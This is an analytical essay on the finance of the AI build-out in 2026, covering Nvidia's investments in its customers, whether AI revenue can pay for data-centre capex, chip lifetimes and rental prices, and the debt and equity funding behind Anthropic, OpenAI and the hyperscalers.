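Nvidia also puts money into the companies that buy its chips. People call this a **circular deal** because the money can come straight back to Nvidia as revenue. In October 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion in a Meta share offering, and Meta committed to using more of Nvidia's newest hardware, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026).

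The table traces the money, assuming Meta spends the full $3 billion on Nvidia hardware. Each step shows the change in what the two companies hold.

| $ billion | Nvidia's cash | Nvidia's stake in Meta | Meta's cash | Meta's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new Meta shares | −3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | – |
| Meta buys Nvidia hardware | +3.0 | – | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Nvidia covers its production costs | −0.8 | – | – | – |
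| Total | −0.8 | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |

Nvidia has in effect swapped hardware for shares. It reports $3 billion of revenue and about $2.2 billion of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $0.8 billion. If Meta's shares keep their value, Nvidia is as well off as if it had sold the hardware to an unrelated buyer and bought the shares on the stock market.

If the shares became worthless and chips had been scarce at the time of the deal, Nvidia would have lost the $3 billion in cash that another customer would have paid for the same hardware, which is more than the $0.8 billion it spent on production.

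The deal barely affects how much Meta can build. Meta's capex was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, so $3 billion pays for about eight days of spending. Meta could presumably have sold the shares to other investors or borrowed the money. The deal's main effect is that Nvidia's shareholders now bear some of the risk that Meta's AI spending disappoints.

A stake in a young cloud company with few other sources of money would be different, because the company might not buy the chips without it. Even then, the investment would not immediately add to the world's capacity. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on the November call that every cloud company it serves is using all its Nvidia capacity. With chips this scarce, an investment helps one buyer get hardware that another would have taken. Total capacity rises later, and only if TSMC and the memory makers expand in response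 to the additional orders.

Nvidia told investors that it charges all customers on the same basis and gives priority to those with a site and funding ready. An investment from Nvidia could therefore move a customer up the queue without special treatment, because it provides the funding. Nvidia also guarantees some of its customers' obligations, which can help them borrow.

### Do circular deals inflate demand?

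Axios' *Nvidia almighty* reports critics' argument that Nvidia helps finance customers who then spend heavily on its hardware, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its own money. The article cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that Nvidia is involved in more than $750 billion of AI investments, financing deals and partnerships. That figure is a poor measure of the demand that Nvidia finances itself, because it includes other companies' money and partnerships that may involve little cash from Nvidia.

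A simple calculation shows how far such deals could raise sales on their own. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit. Suppose it invests $100 in a start-up that has no paying customers, and the start-up spends it all on chips. Nvidia makes $56 of profit and invests that in the start-up, which buys another $56 of chips. The next round is $32, then $18, and so on. If this continued indefinitely, total sales would be

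100 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ $230

Nvidia would report $230 of revenue from $100 of its own money, although nobody outside the loop had paid anything. The critics are therefore right that circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is. But less money returns each round because Nvidia has to pay its suppliers, staff and taxes, so sales can keep growing only if someone else puts money in.

This supports the usual reply to the critics, that final customers must eventually cover the cost. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, dismissed the concern and said the investments would bring "tremendous returns" at low risk. If the start-up's customers pay enough for its services, the investment only brought its chip purchases forward. The reply is less reassuring about the next year or two, because investors and lenders can cover the cost instead of customers for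 a long time, as they have at OpenAI.

Direct circular demand for Nvidia's chips seems fairly small. Kress expects the main AI developers to provide about 15% of data-centre revenue this year, or around $60 billion. Even if suppliers' investments paid for all of that, the other 85% would come from elsewhere. But hyperscalers also buy Nvidia's chips to rent to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the 15% counts only what the developers buy for themselves, Nvidia depends on them for considerably more of its revenue.

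Rents are another check on demand for the chips, because owners of unwanted chips would be cutting prices. Kress said that some customers had renewed contracts for older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch. Even though B300 rents fell in the autumn, this is good evidence that the chips are in use, but weaker evidence that final customers are paying for them.

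Nvidia has reasons to invest in customers even when they could pay without its help. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are developing their own chips, and that OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip beats Nvidia's on some tasks. Nvidia may keep some of this business by investing in customers that commit to using its hardware. Such deals move orders from one chip supplier to another and need not raise total demand.

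The greater danger for Nvidia is that its losses would come at the same time. If AI developers' sales disappointed, Nvidia would lose orders, its stakes in customers would fall in value, and customers that had taken longer to pay might not pay in full. It would still have to pay for the memory and other parts it had promised to buy. Memory makers would then learn how far they could hold Nvidia to its contracts, possibly just as the factories they had built because of those contracts began production.

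## If the AI industry were one company, could it fund its own growth?

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same three months, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent up to $207 billion on capex, almost eight times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out most of the other companies that sell AI, counts Amazon's warehouses as AI spending, and values chips at what Nvidia charges, which is far more than they cost to make.

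A better test is to treat all the companies in the industry, from chipmakers to chatbot developers, as one, so that payments between them cancel out. Hyperscalers don't report their AI results separately, so several figures below are rough estimates, given as ranges.

### What final customers pay

Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding assistant. The assistant's maker pays Anthropic $12 to use a model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $7 for computing. The three companies report combined sales of $39, but only $20 came from outside the industry.

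Newton removed this kind of double counting to reach his mid-2026 total of $116 billion to $140 billion a year. The total included $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, whose combined revenue reached an annual rate of $108 billion by the third quarter. The rest of the total is his own estimate: about $15 billion for Google's Gemini, $4 billion to $8 billion for smaller developers such as xAI, and $25 billion to $45 billion for application companies after subtracting the fees they pay to developers. The last figure is probably too high, because it includes firms like Palantir and Databricks that also sell ordinary software.

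Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs advertising systems or serves companies that rent chips directly.

The growth of the three largest clouds gives a rough idea of the size of those rentals. Their combined quarterly revenue rose by about $39 billion in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI probably accounted for $10 billion to $15 billion of the increase, and growth of 15% to 20% in ordinary cloud services would add another $11 billion to $14 billion. That leaves $10 billion to $19 billion. Some of this came from one-off sales of Google's TPU systems, and some from application companies that Newton's estimate already covers, so $5 billion to $15 billion a quarter is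 a safer range. Microsoft's own AI products, such as its Copilot assistants, need a separate estimate.

Advertising gains are the hardest item to estimate. Alphabet and Meta sell very roughly $600 billion of advertising a year, so if AI has raised that by 2% to 10%, the gain is about $10 billion to $60 billion. Only money that would otherwise have gone to outside companies, such as television networks, or stayed unspent counts as a gain. When better AI helps Meta win an advertiser from Google, the combined company gains nothing because it owns both.

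| $ billion a year, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 108 | 108 |
| Google's Gemini and smaller developers | 19 | 23 |
| AI applications, after fees to developers | 25 | 45 |
| Microsoft's own AI products | 5 | 20 |
| AI computing sold to other firms | 20 | 60 |
| **AI sales** | **177** | **256** |
| Advertising gains from AI | 10 | 60 |
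| **AI sales and advertising gains** | **187** | **316** |

The table leaves out most Chinese companies, and the capex figures leave out their data centres. Including them would change little, because Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

### What new capacity costs

About $25 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex went to businesses other than its cloud division. Excluding that amount, the four hyperscalers spent $183 billion in the quarter. Some of that went to storage, ordinary servers and equipment for search. If those made up 5% to 20% of the spending, AI capex was $146 billion to $173 billion, or roughly $585 billion to $695 billion at an annual rate.

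Other companies build AI capacity too, including Oracle, SpaceX and smaller clouds such as CoreWeave. Newton puts private investment in data centres in 2026 at more than $250 billion, some of which overlaps with hyperscalers' spending. Allowing $100 billion to $200 billion for these other companies brings the industry's AI capex to between $700 billion and $900 billion a year. The calculations below use $800 billion.

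This figure still includes the profits of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. When a hyperscaler pays $100 for a chip that cost its suppliers $40 to make, the suppliers earn $60 in profit. If one company owned them all, it would spend only $40.

Processors and servers make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, according to FactSet. If suppliers keep 60% of that spending as profit, $36 of every $100 of capex is supplier profit and $64 goes to outsiders. The assumed profit share is lower than the share for Nvidia hardware alone, because server assemblers have thin margins and some hyperscalers design their own chips. The combined company would also have to expand its chip factories, and $6 per $100 of capex is a reasonable allowance for that. TSMC and Micron together spent about $55 billion on capex in a recent year, though chip prices already cover wear on existing factories.

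Capacity that costs $100 at market prices therefore costs the combined company about $70, and $800 billion of capex becomes $560 billion. We can use this lower figure to test whether AI produces enough cash in total, but not whether the companies that need the cash will have it, because in reality Nvidia does not return its profit to its customers.

### The industry's cash yield

The combined company has to pay for staff, marketing and other running costs from its AI sales. Anthropic spent about $4.6 billion in cash on non-compute costs in the third quarter. If a third of OpenAI's costs were non-compute, it spent another $7 billion. At that rate, the two spend about $46 billion a year, and $40 billion is a plausible allowance for everyone else. Electricity, maintenance and similar costs add about $25 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate that running a data centre for a year costs 2.4% of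 what it cost to build. Total running costs are therefore about $110 billion, which leaves $67 billion to $146 billion of cash from AI sales, or $77 billion to $206 billion if advertising gains are included.

Newton puts cumulative investment in AI infrastructure at $2.1 trillion by the end of 2026. Roughly $0.8 trillion of that was invested after March and had mostly not begun to earn revenue by the third quarter. Subtracting that amount, and a fifth of the rest for non-AI work, leaves about $1 trillion of capacity in service at market prices, or $700 billion at the combined company's cost. The cash yield on AI sales alone is then 0.07 to 0.15 at market prices and 0.10 to 0.21 at the combined company's cost.

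Newton's own yield is only 2.6%. He used revenue figures from February and May, and included only what AI developers and applications pay for computing. He also counted all of 2026's planned spending as if the capacity were already in service, which he notes makes the yield too low.

The next table applies the growth formula to these yields, assuming full reinvestment, a one-year delivery lag and losses of 20% a year. The last row adds the cross-subsidy. The four hyperscalers' operating cash flow was up to $181 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting the AI developers' combined loss of about $8 billion and the hyperscalers' non-AI capex leaves roughly $125 billion, or $500 billion annualised.

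| Cash available for AI capacity | $ billion a year | Growth at market prices | Growth with suppliers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales | 67 to 146 | −12% to −5% | −9% to +1% |
| AI sales and advertising gains | 77 to 206 | −11% to 0% | −8% to +8% |
| All of the hyperscalers' businesses | about 500 | 23% | 38% |

AI sales alone would therefore not pay for growth in late 2026, and probably would not sustain current capacity for long. With the cross-subsidy, the combined company could grow quickly, though much more slowly than the four hyperscalers' capex, which grew 84% over the year.

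These yields are much lower than the rack owner's yield of about 0.8 at a rent of $6 an hour. The $1 trillion of capacity is equivalent to about 26 of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centres. If all of it earned $6 per processor-hour, it would bring in some $800 billion a year after running costs, but final customers pay less than a third of that for AI. Posted rents apply only to the capacity on the market. Hyperscalers use a large part of the rest themselves, some tenants signed cheaper contracts years ago, and others pay with investors' money. A single owner can therefore earn enough to grow 44% a year even though the industry as a whole cannot.

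### Three-year chips and six-year chips

The growth rates also depend on how long chips stay useful. Companies assume five or six years in their accounts, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue for three or four. The dispute matters more now because short-lived equipment makes up a larger share of spending. According to FactSet, processors and servers have risen from about 43% of hyperscalers' capex in 2022 to about 60%.

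The table below shows what it would cost, on average, to replace worn-out equipment and keep capacity constant. It assumes that buildings and power equipment last 15 years.

| $ billion a year | Three-year chips | Six-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| At market prices | 227 | 127 |
| With suppliers merged | 127 | 77 |

If the combined company bought chips at market prices and they lasted three years, it could not maintain its capacity even in the most generous case, with $206 billion of cash including advertising gains. If chips lasted six years and the suppliers were merged into the company, its AI sales would probably cover replacement, with a little left over. Chip life has less effect on growth once the cross-subsidy is included. At market prices, growth would then be 30% a year with six-year chips and 21% with three-year chips.

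Most of this cost is still to come because most of the equipment is new. Chips installed in 2025 will need replacing in 2028 if they last three years, or in 2031 if they last six, leaving three more years for AI revenue to grow.

It can make sense to replace a chip long before it breaks. Running costs come to about 17 cents per processor-hour on Epoch AI's figures, so an owner with spare space and power should keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than that. But if power is scarce, the old chip uses power that would let a new one do several times as much work. Power shortages could therefore shorten the working life of old chips even while strong demand keeps their rents high.

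### What rental prices show

Rental prices for older chips are the best available evidence on useful life, and until the autumn of 2026 they supported the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year contract price of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By May it was $2.65, up from $1.95 a year earlier, according to *Neoclouds*, an analysis of specialist AI clouds. ARPU reports that Amazon then raised reservation prices for its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20%. FactSet found that second-hand prices were also holding up, even for the older A100.

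All this happened during a shortage, when even inefficient chips can be rented out. Rents had fallen earlier, when supply was less tight. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling* reports that the rent for a B200 fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later, even though the chip was nearly new.

The market then seemed to turn in late November 2026, when The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents. In December it published *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, in which brokers describe AI start-ups quietly trying to sublet capacity. Prices on some long-term leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of this reporting. One start-up reselling capacity takes in tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so not all the sellers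 are failing.

Figures from the data firm Silicon Data appear to show the opposite. Between May and November, B200 rents rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The spot figure is consistent with a recent fall, since a rent that rose 60% by October and then dropped 20% would still be 28% higher than in May.

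The long contracts are harder to reconcile. If two-year rents had fallen 30% to 40% across the whole market and still ended 14% above their May level, they must first have risen by 63% to 90%. More likely, the steep cuts came from a few sellers in a hurry, or came too late to affect the November average. Rents on longer contracts did rise less in Silicon Data's figures, which is one sign of caution. Customers would pay much more for a chip immediately, but only a little more for one they would keep for two years, presumably because they expected the shortage to ease.

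They had reason to expect that, since JPMorgan estimates, in a figure cited by Parekh, that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If H100 rents stay well above running costs while those chips arrive, the case for six-year chip lives will be much stronger. A few weeks of discounts don't show that three years is right, but the high rents of mid-2026 supported six years less strongly than they appeared to at the time.

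### If outside capital stopped

If lenders and investors stopped funding the industry, and hyperscalers put all the cash from their other businesses into AI, capex would fall by nearly 40%, from $800 billion to about $500 billion a year. FactSet's debt figures suggest a similar cut. The five hyperscalers' debt grew by an amount equal to 32% of their capex in the year to mid-2026, up from 9% in the 2024 financial year. Without new borrowing, they would have had to cut capex by about a third or draw on their reserves.

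Existing cash would delay the cut. Anthropic's $131 billion, for instance, would cover about five months of the industry's $300 billion yearly gap, though Anthropic is unlikely to spend all of it on other companies' data centres.

If hyperscalers' shareholders also refused to let advertising and retail profits pay for AI, so that AI literally had to pay for itself in 2026, capex could be only $67 billion to $206 billion, a fall of 74% to 92%. This is unlikely, because Alphabet and Amazon would have to abandon a business that they expect to be very profitable.

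The amount of new computing power would fall less than the dollars spent on it, because chip suppliers with fewer buyers would have to cut their prices. If they gave up all their profit, $500 billion would buy nearly 90% as much capacity as $800 billion buys now. They would resist cuts that deep, but their margins are large enough for price cuts to offset much of the drop in spending. Newton warns that slower capex would restore the returns on AI infrastructure but also cause hardware makers' earnings to collapse. For the combined company, these effects would largely cancel out, since a lower chip price costs the supplier exactly what it saves the buyer.

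Lenders are more likely to raise interest rates than to stop lending, and they would start with the weakest borrowers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on nearly all its debt, which relies on customers with strong credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. For a $38 billion data centre built entirely with debt, paying 15% rather than 7% adds $3 billion a year in interest, or about 57 cents per processor-hour. An owner who collects $6 per processor-hour can afford that, but an owner with a long contract at $2 might not be able to.

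### How many doublings would close the gap?

The mid-range figure for AI sales in late 2026 is about $216 billion a year, and roughly half of that is left after running costs. If that share stayed at half, sales would have to reach $1.6 trillion, or 2.9 doublings, for the combined company to pay for $800 billion of capex at market prices. Merging the suppliers into the company lowers the target to $1.1 trillion, or 2.4 doublings. Running costs might also grow more slowly than sales. If 70% of sales were left over, 2.4 doublings would be enough even without merging the suppliers.

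How long this takes depends on capex as well as revenue. The last column of the table uses growth of about 37%, the rate implied by Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027.

| Growth of AI sales | Years to close the gap if capex stays at $800 billion | Years if capex grows 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 200% a year | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100% a year | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% a year | 4.9 | 22 |

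The top row is the combined growth of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter. It almost certainly overstates the growth of the whole industry, and OpenAI's sales had stopped growing by November. Tripling every year has some precedent. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, but it also notes that growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue.

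Revenue can grow faster than spending on compute, at least for a while. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute was less than five times as high, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Earlier forecasts underestimated this growth. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger and Kidd (2025) asked whether AI developers' revenue would catch up with their need for capital before investors ran out of money. They cited Anthropic's base case of $12 billion in revenue for all of 2027, which the company exceeded in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

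There are also good reasons to expect slower growth. Ramp's economist told Phillips that businesses can now do a lot of their work with a fairly cheap model. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models after corporate customers moved tasks to cheaper Chinese models. When those customers run a free Chinese model on an American cloud, the combined company still collects the fee for computing but loses the part of the sale that would have gone to the model's developer.

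AI sales growth of 100% a year therefore seems a reasonable central guess. At that rate, the result depends mostly on how fast the hyperscalers increase capex. The gap would close in under three years if capex stopped growing, or in more than five if it grew 37% a year. According to Newton, Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2027, an increase of 42% to 81%. At the upper end of that range, AI sales that doubled every year would barely gain on capex.

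### Other estimates of the revenue required

Published estimates of the revenue needed to justify the spending vary from $350 billion to $2 trillion a year, largely because they measure different things.

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that paying for one year's AI chips and data centres would take $600 billion in revenue. He took Nvidia's expected annual sales of $150 billion, doubled them to include the rest of the data centre, and doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. At Nvidia's latest quarterly sales rate, equal to $463 billion a year, the same method gives about $1.85 trillion. That is the total revenue needed over the equipment's whole life. Spread over six years, it is about $310 billion a year for each year of purchases at that rate.

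The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030, because it expected capex of $500 billion a year and assumed that cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue on capex. Actual capex passed Bain's 2030 figure four years early, and with capex of $800 billion, the same calculation gives $3.2 trillion. Spending a quarter of revenue on capex suits a mature business with many other costs. The combined company has about half its revenue left after running costs, so it could spend that half on capex if it paid no dividends.

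JPMorgan's November 2025 estimate was much lower. It put the revenue needed for a 10% return on about $5 trillion of investment through 2030 at $650 billion a year, indefinitely. The return alone would take $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for depreciation and running costs. If chips last six years, depreciation on $5 trillion of capacity would exceed $600 billion a year, so the estimate looks too low unless the owners pay for replacements in some other way.

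Newton's July 2026 estimate covers only the cost of replacing infrastructure as it wears out. He calculates that infrastructure must earn 10% of its cost each year if it lasts ten years, or 14% if it lasts seven, and he calls both lifetimes very generous. For $2.1 trillion of infrastructure, that is $210 billion to $300 billion a year. He assumes that AI developers pass 60% of their revenue on to infrastructure, so they would need annual revenue of $350 billion to $500 billion, compared with about $130 billion in the third quarter at an annual rate. If chips last three years and buildings last 15, the required revenue rises to about $800 billion. These amounts would only maintain the capacity that owners will have paid for by the end of 2026, leaving nothing for lenders, shareholders or growth.

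## How much outside money is available, and what would cut it off?

In late 2026 the AI industry was spending about $300 billion a year more on capacity than AI sales and the hyperscalers' other businesses could pay for. Investors covered the difference easily. The table lists some of the largest amounts they supplied during the year. The debt total is a Federal Reserve figure reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and OpenAI's total comes from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

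| Raised in 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Debt tied to advanced computing, to October | over 680 |
| OpenAI, private rounds in March and November | 133 |
| Anthropic, share offering and sale to suppliers in November | 118 |
| Alphabet, share sale in June | 85 |
| Anthropic, private round in May | 65 |

Together these come to more than $1 trillion, over three times the yearly shortfall. The comparison slightly overstates the money available, because some borrowers were probably replacing old debt, and others were raising money for 2027 or later.

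### The move to debt and new shares

The five hyperscalers' added debt rose from 9% to 32% of their capex by mid-2026. Based on FactSet's capex figures, that means they took on about $157 billion of extra debt in twelve months.

Bond sales show the same change. The five companies issued an average of about $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures cited by 金融界. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion for 2026. Other totals are higher because they count more borrowers. 金融界's total including data-centre developers was nearly $368 billion by late October, more than six times the figure a year earlier. The Fed's $680 billion figure is broader still, though it leaves out some private placements, according to EconoTimes'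 *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale was the largest ever by a listed company, but only about half of it, $44.75 billion, was new money for things like data centres. This new money included $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway and would pay for less than one quarter of Alphabet's capex. The other $40 billion is a programme of gradual sales, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares as pay. Alphabet would otherwise have paid this tax from its own cash, so the programme still frees cash for building.

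In its November offering, Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares, 38% more than it had planned a few weeks earlier, at a price above its expected range. Anthropic says it raised $117.6 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $81.3 billion, which excludes the private sale and the extra shares the underwriters later bought.

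More than a fifth of Anthropic's new money therefore came from companies that supply it or its suppliers. The offering would have been a record even without their money. The offering and the $131 billion left from earlier rounds give Anthropic roughly $250 billion, enough to cover its compute commitments for more than two years with no revenue.

Equity is a plentiful source of money for AI developers mainly because investors value them at more than 20 times their annual revenue, and it would shrink quickly if those valuations fell. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so it raised $117.6 billion by selling about 8% of itself. At a third of that valuation, it would have had to sell nearly a quarter of itself to raise the same amount.

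OpenAI's latest round is a test of whether disappointing revenue would cut off outside money, because it came a month after news that revenue was far below what the company had indicated. OpenAI received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. Some investors may have agreed to terms before the news, but they still sent the money afterwards. The full $20 billion would cover only about five months of OpenAI's cash burn. The $122 billion from March is a much larger cushion, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

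### How Anthropic borrowed against future revenue

A young AI developer can get computing capacity without itself raising the money to buy it. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding Anthropic's building programme, with $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for the data centres to hold them.

AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several banks. Anthropic's payments over the five-year lease cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the equipment they could seize. Lending to a separate company also lets them judge one lease and one set of machines without having to assess everything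 else Anthropic might do.

The debt has three classes. A1, worth $6 billion, pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. A2, worth $24 billion, pays 5.75%. Class B, worth $4.5 billion, pays 8.5% because its holders get nothing until the other two classes have their money back.

Broadcom's promise to the lenders, a **supplier backstop**, covers A1 and A2 but not B. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, Broadcom pays whatever is still owed on A1 and A2, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The table shows how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, ignoring unpaid interest.

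| Racks sell for, $ billion | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B receives | Lenders' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 5.5 |

Even if the racks were worthless, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose only $1 billion of their $30 billion. They are in effect lending to Broadcom, although Anthropic is due to pay first.

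Five data-centre sites use a similar arrangement. At each, a project company borrows money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The five projects have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, and lenders have put up about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power equipment.

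At Lake Mariner, the site with the most detailed terms, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, two percentage points more than A2 pays, even though its backer, Google, is at least as strong a company as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the lease does. Fluidstack's lease lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the racks, so the lenders also depend on somebody wanting the building after its first chips are out of date. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

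### Would the lenders have come without a backstop?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders backed Anthropic early. They provided more than five times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion, so they should be willing to lend much more now that the company is larger. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of systems for OpenAI and Anthropic through 2028.

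Most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google, whose support made the debt cheaper, but probably by less than one might think. B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, partly because they are last in line to be repaid. If all of A1 and A2 had cost that much more, Anthropic's lease would have had to cover an extra $825 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it is about 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace.

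We can be much less certain that it could have borrowed the full amount on those terms. Lenders took on $4.5 billion of risk, or 13% of the total, without Broadcom's support. This is evidence of confidence in Anthropic, especially since buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds wanted a return of 15% to 16%. But it doesn't show that they would have lent another $30 billion without that support.

Backstops also can't grow indefinitely. If 20 gigawatts of systems cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal, the debt would be up to $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of it, its support would be up to $600 billion, more than nine times its revenue in its 2025 financial year. The true exposure would be lower, because early leases would be partly repaid by the time later ones began, but even half would be a lot for one company to guarantee. Either other companies have to share the guarantees,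 or lenders have to accept more deals without them.

Chip designers give similar support when they guarantee the resale value of their processors. 樊志菁 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Fed's findings, reports that makers of graphics processors often do this to help smaller firms borrow. The guarantee costs the designer nothing while the processors hold their value, but it becomes expensive when many owners try to sell at once. The designer's own sales are likely to be falling at the same time.

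Dependence on a few customers is a related problem. Suppose a fund makes ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of three or more is about 1%. If all ten borrowers depend on rent from the same AI developer, there is a 5% chance that they all default together. A lender who has bought Oracle's bonds, a slice of AI XPV's debt and a loan to one of Fluidstack's landlords may think it has spread its risk, although the three investments depend on only two AI developers between them.

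Epoch AI's conclusion nevertheless looks right for 2026 and probably for 2027. Anthropic's share sale strengthens it, because a company with $250 billion in cash needs a guarantor much less than one with $9 billion in revenue. The conclusion is weaker for OpenAI, which has no comparable profits, and for the small clouds and developers that need someone else's credit to borrow at all. The case study also covers less than $50 billion of lending, while Anthropic and OpenAI have commitments of roughly $1.6 trillion.

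### Credit ratings

Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Grades of BBB− and above count as **investment grade**, and many insurers and bond funds can hold little or no debt with a lower grade. A company that loses investment grade must borrow from a much smaller group of lenders and pay them more.

S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, in July 2026, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and reliance on a few customers. OpenAI is the most important of these customers, since Oracle has borrowed largely to build capacity for it. The downgrade did not stop Oracle from raising money, but more of the money is coming from equity. In the year to May 2026, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity. For the following year it planned about $20 billion of each. Shareholders are therefore taking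 over a large part of the risk from lenders, and the new shares reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.

The other four hyperscalers have much more room to borrow. FactSet reports that credit-rating agencies typically consider downgrading companies like these when net debt (debt minus cash) reaches 1 to 1.5 times **EBITDA**, a measure of yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. All four are well below that range.

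A ceiling on the ratio of net debt to EBITDA allows more borrowing as earnings grow. The four companies' operating cash flow was up to $725 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. If their EBITDA is about that size and grows 23% a year, they could add about $167 billion of net debt a year while keeping total net debt equal to EBITDA, or $250 billion a year at a ratio of 1.5. Both are less than the industry's yearly shortfall of $300 billion. The companies can borrow faster for a while because they start with little debt, but eventually they would have to accept lower credit ratings, sell shares or slow their expansion.

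The hyperscalers' $820 billion of leases that have not started could use up their room to borrow sooner, because rating agencies generally treat lease payments as debt once a lease begins.

### How much can one lender hold?

Most insurers, banks and funds limit how much they lend to any one borrower, and often to any one industry, so that a single failure can't ruin them. A lender that reaches its limit has to stop buying AI companies' bonds, even if it still considers them a good investment.

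Lenders would take time to reach these limits because they add to their holdings gradually. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to the Fed. An insurer that starts with 3% of its bonds in AI, replaces 15% of its portfolio each year and buys in proportion to that market would have about 7% in AI after one year and 11% after two. If its limit were 10%, it would have to reduce AI's share of its purchases during the second year. If many lenders reached such limits together, there could suddenly be too few buyers, even if nothing had gone wrong at the borrowers.

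The Bank of England's figures suggest more room for AI debt, with hyperscalers' bonds making up only about 8% of investment-grade issuance. The Bank counts fewer AI borrowers than the Fed does, and the Fed also excludes banks' own bonds from the comparison. But if hyperscaler issuance doubled every year while other issuance stayed flat, the Bank's 8% share would rise to about 15% in 2027 and 26% in 2028. The bond market can absorb one or two large increases in AI debt, but not annual doubling for many years.

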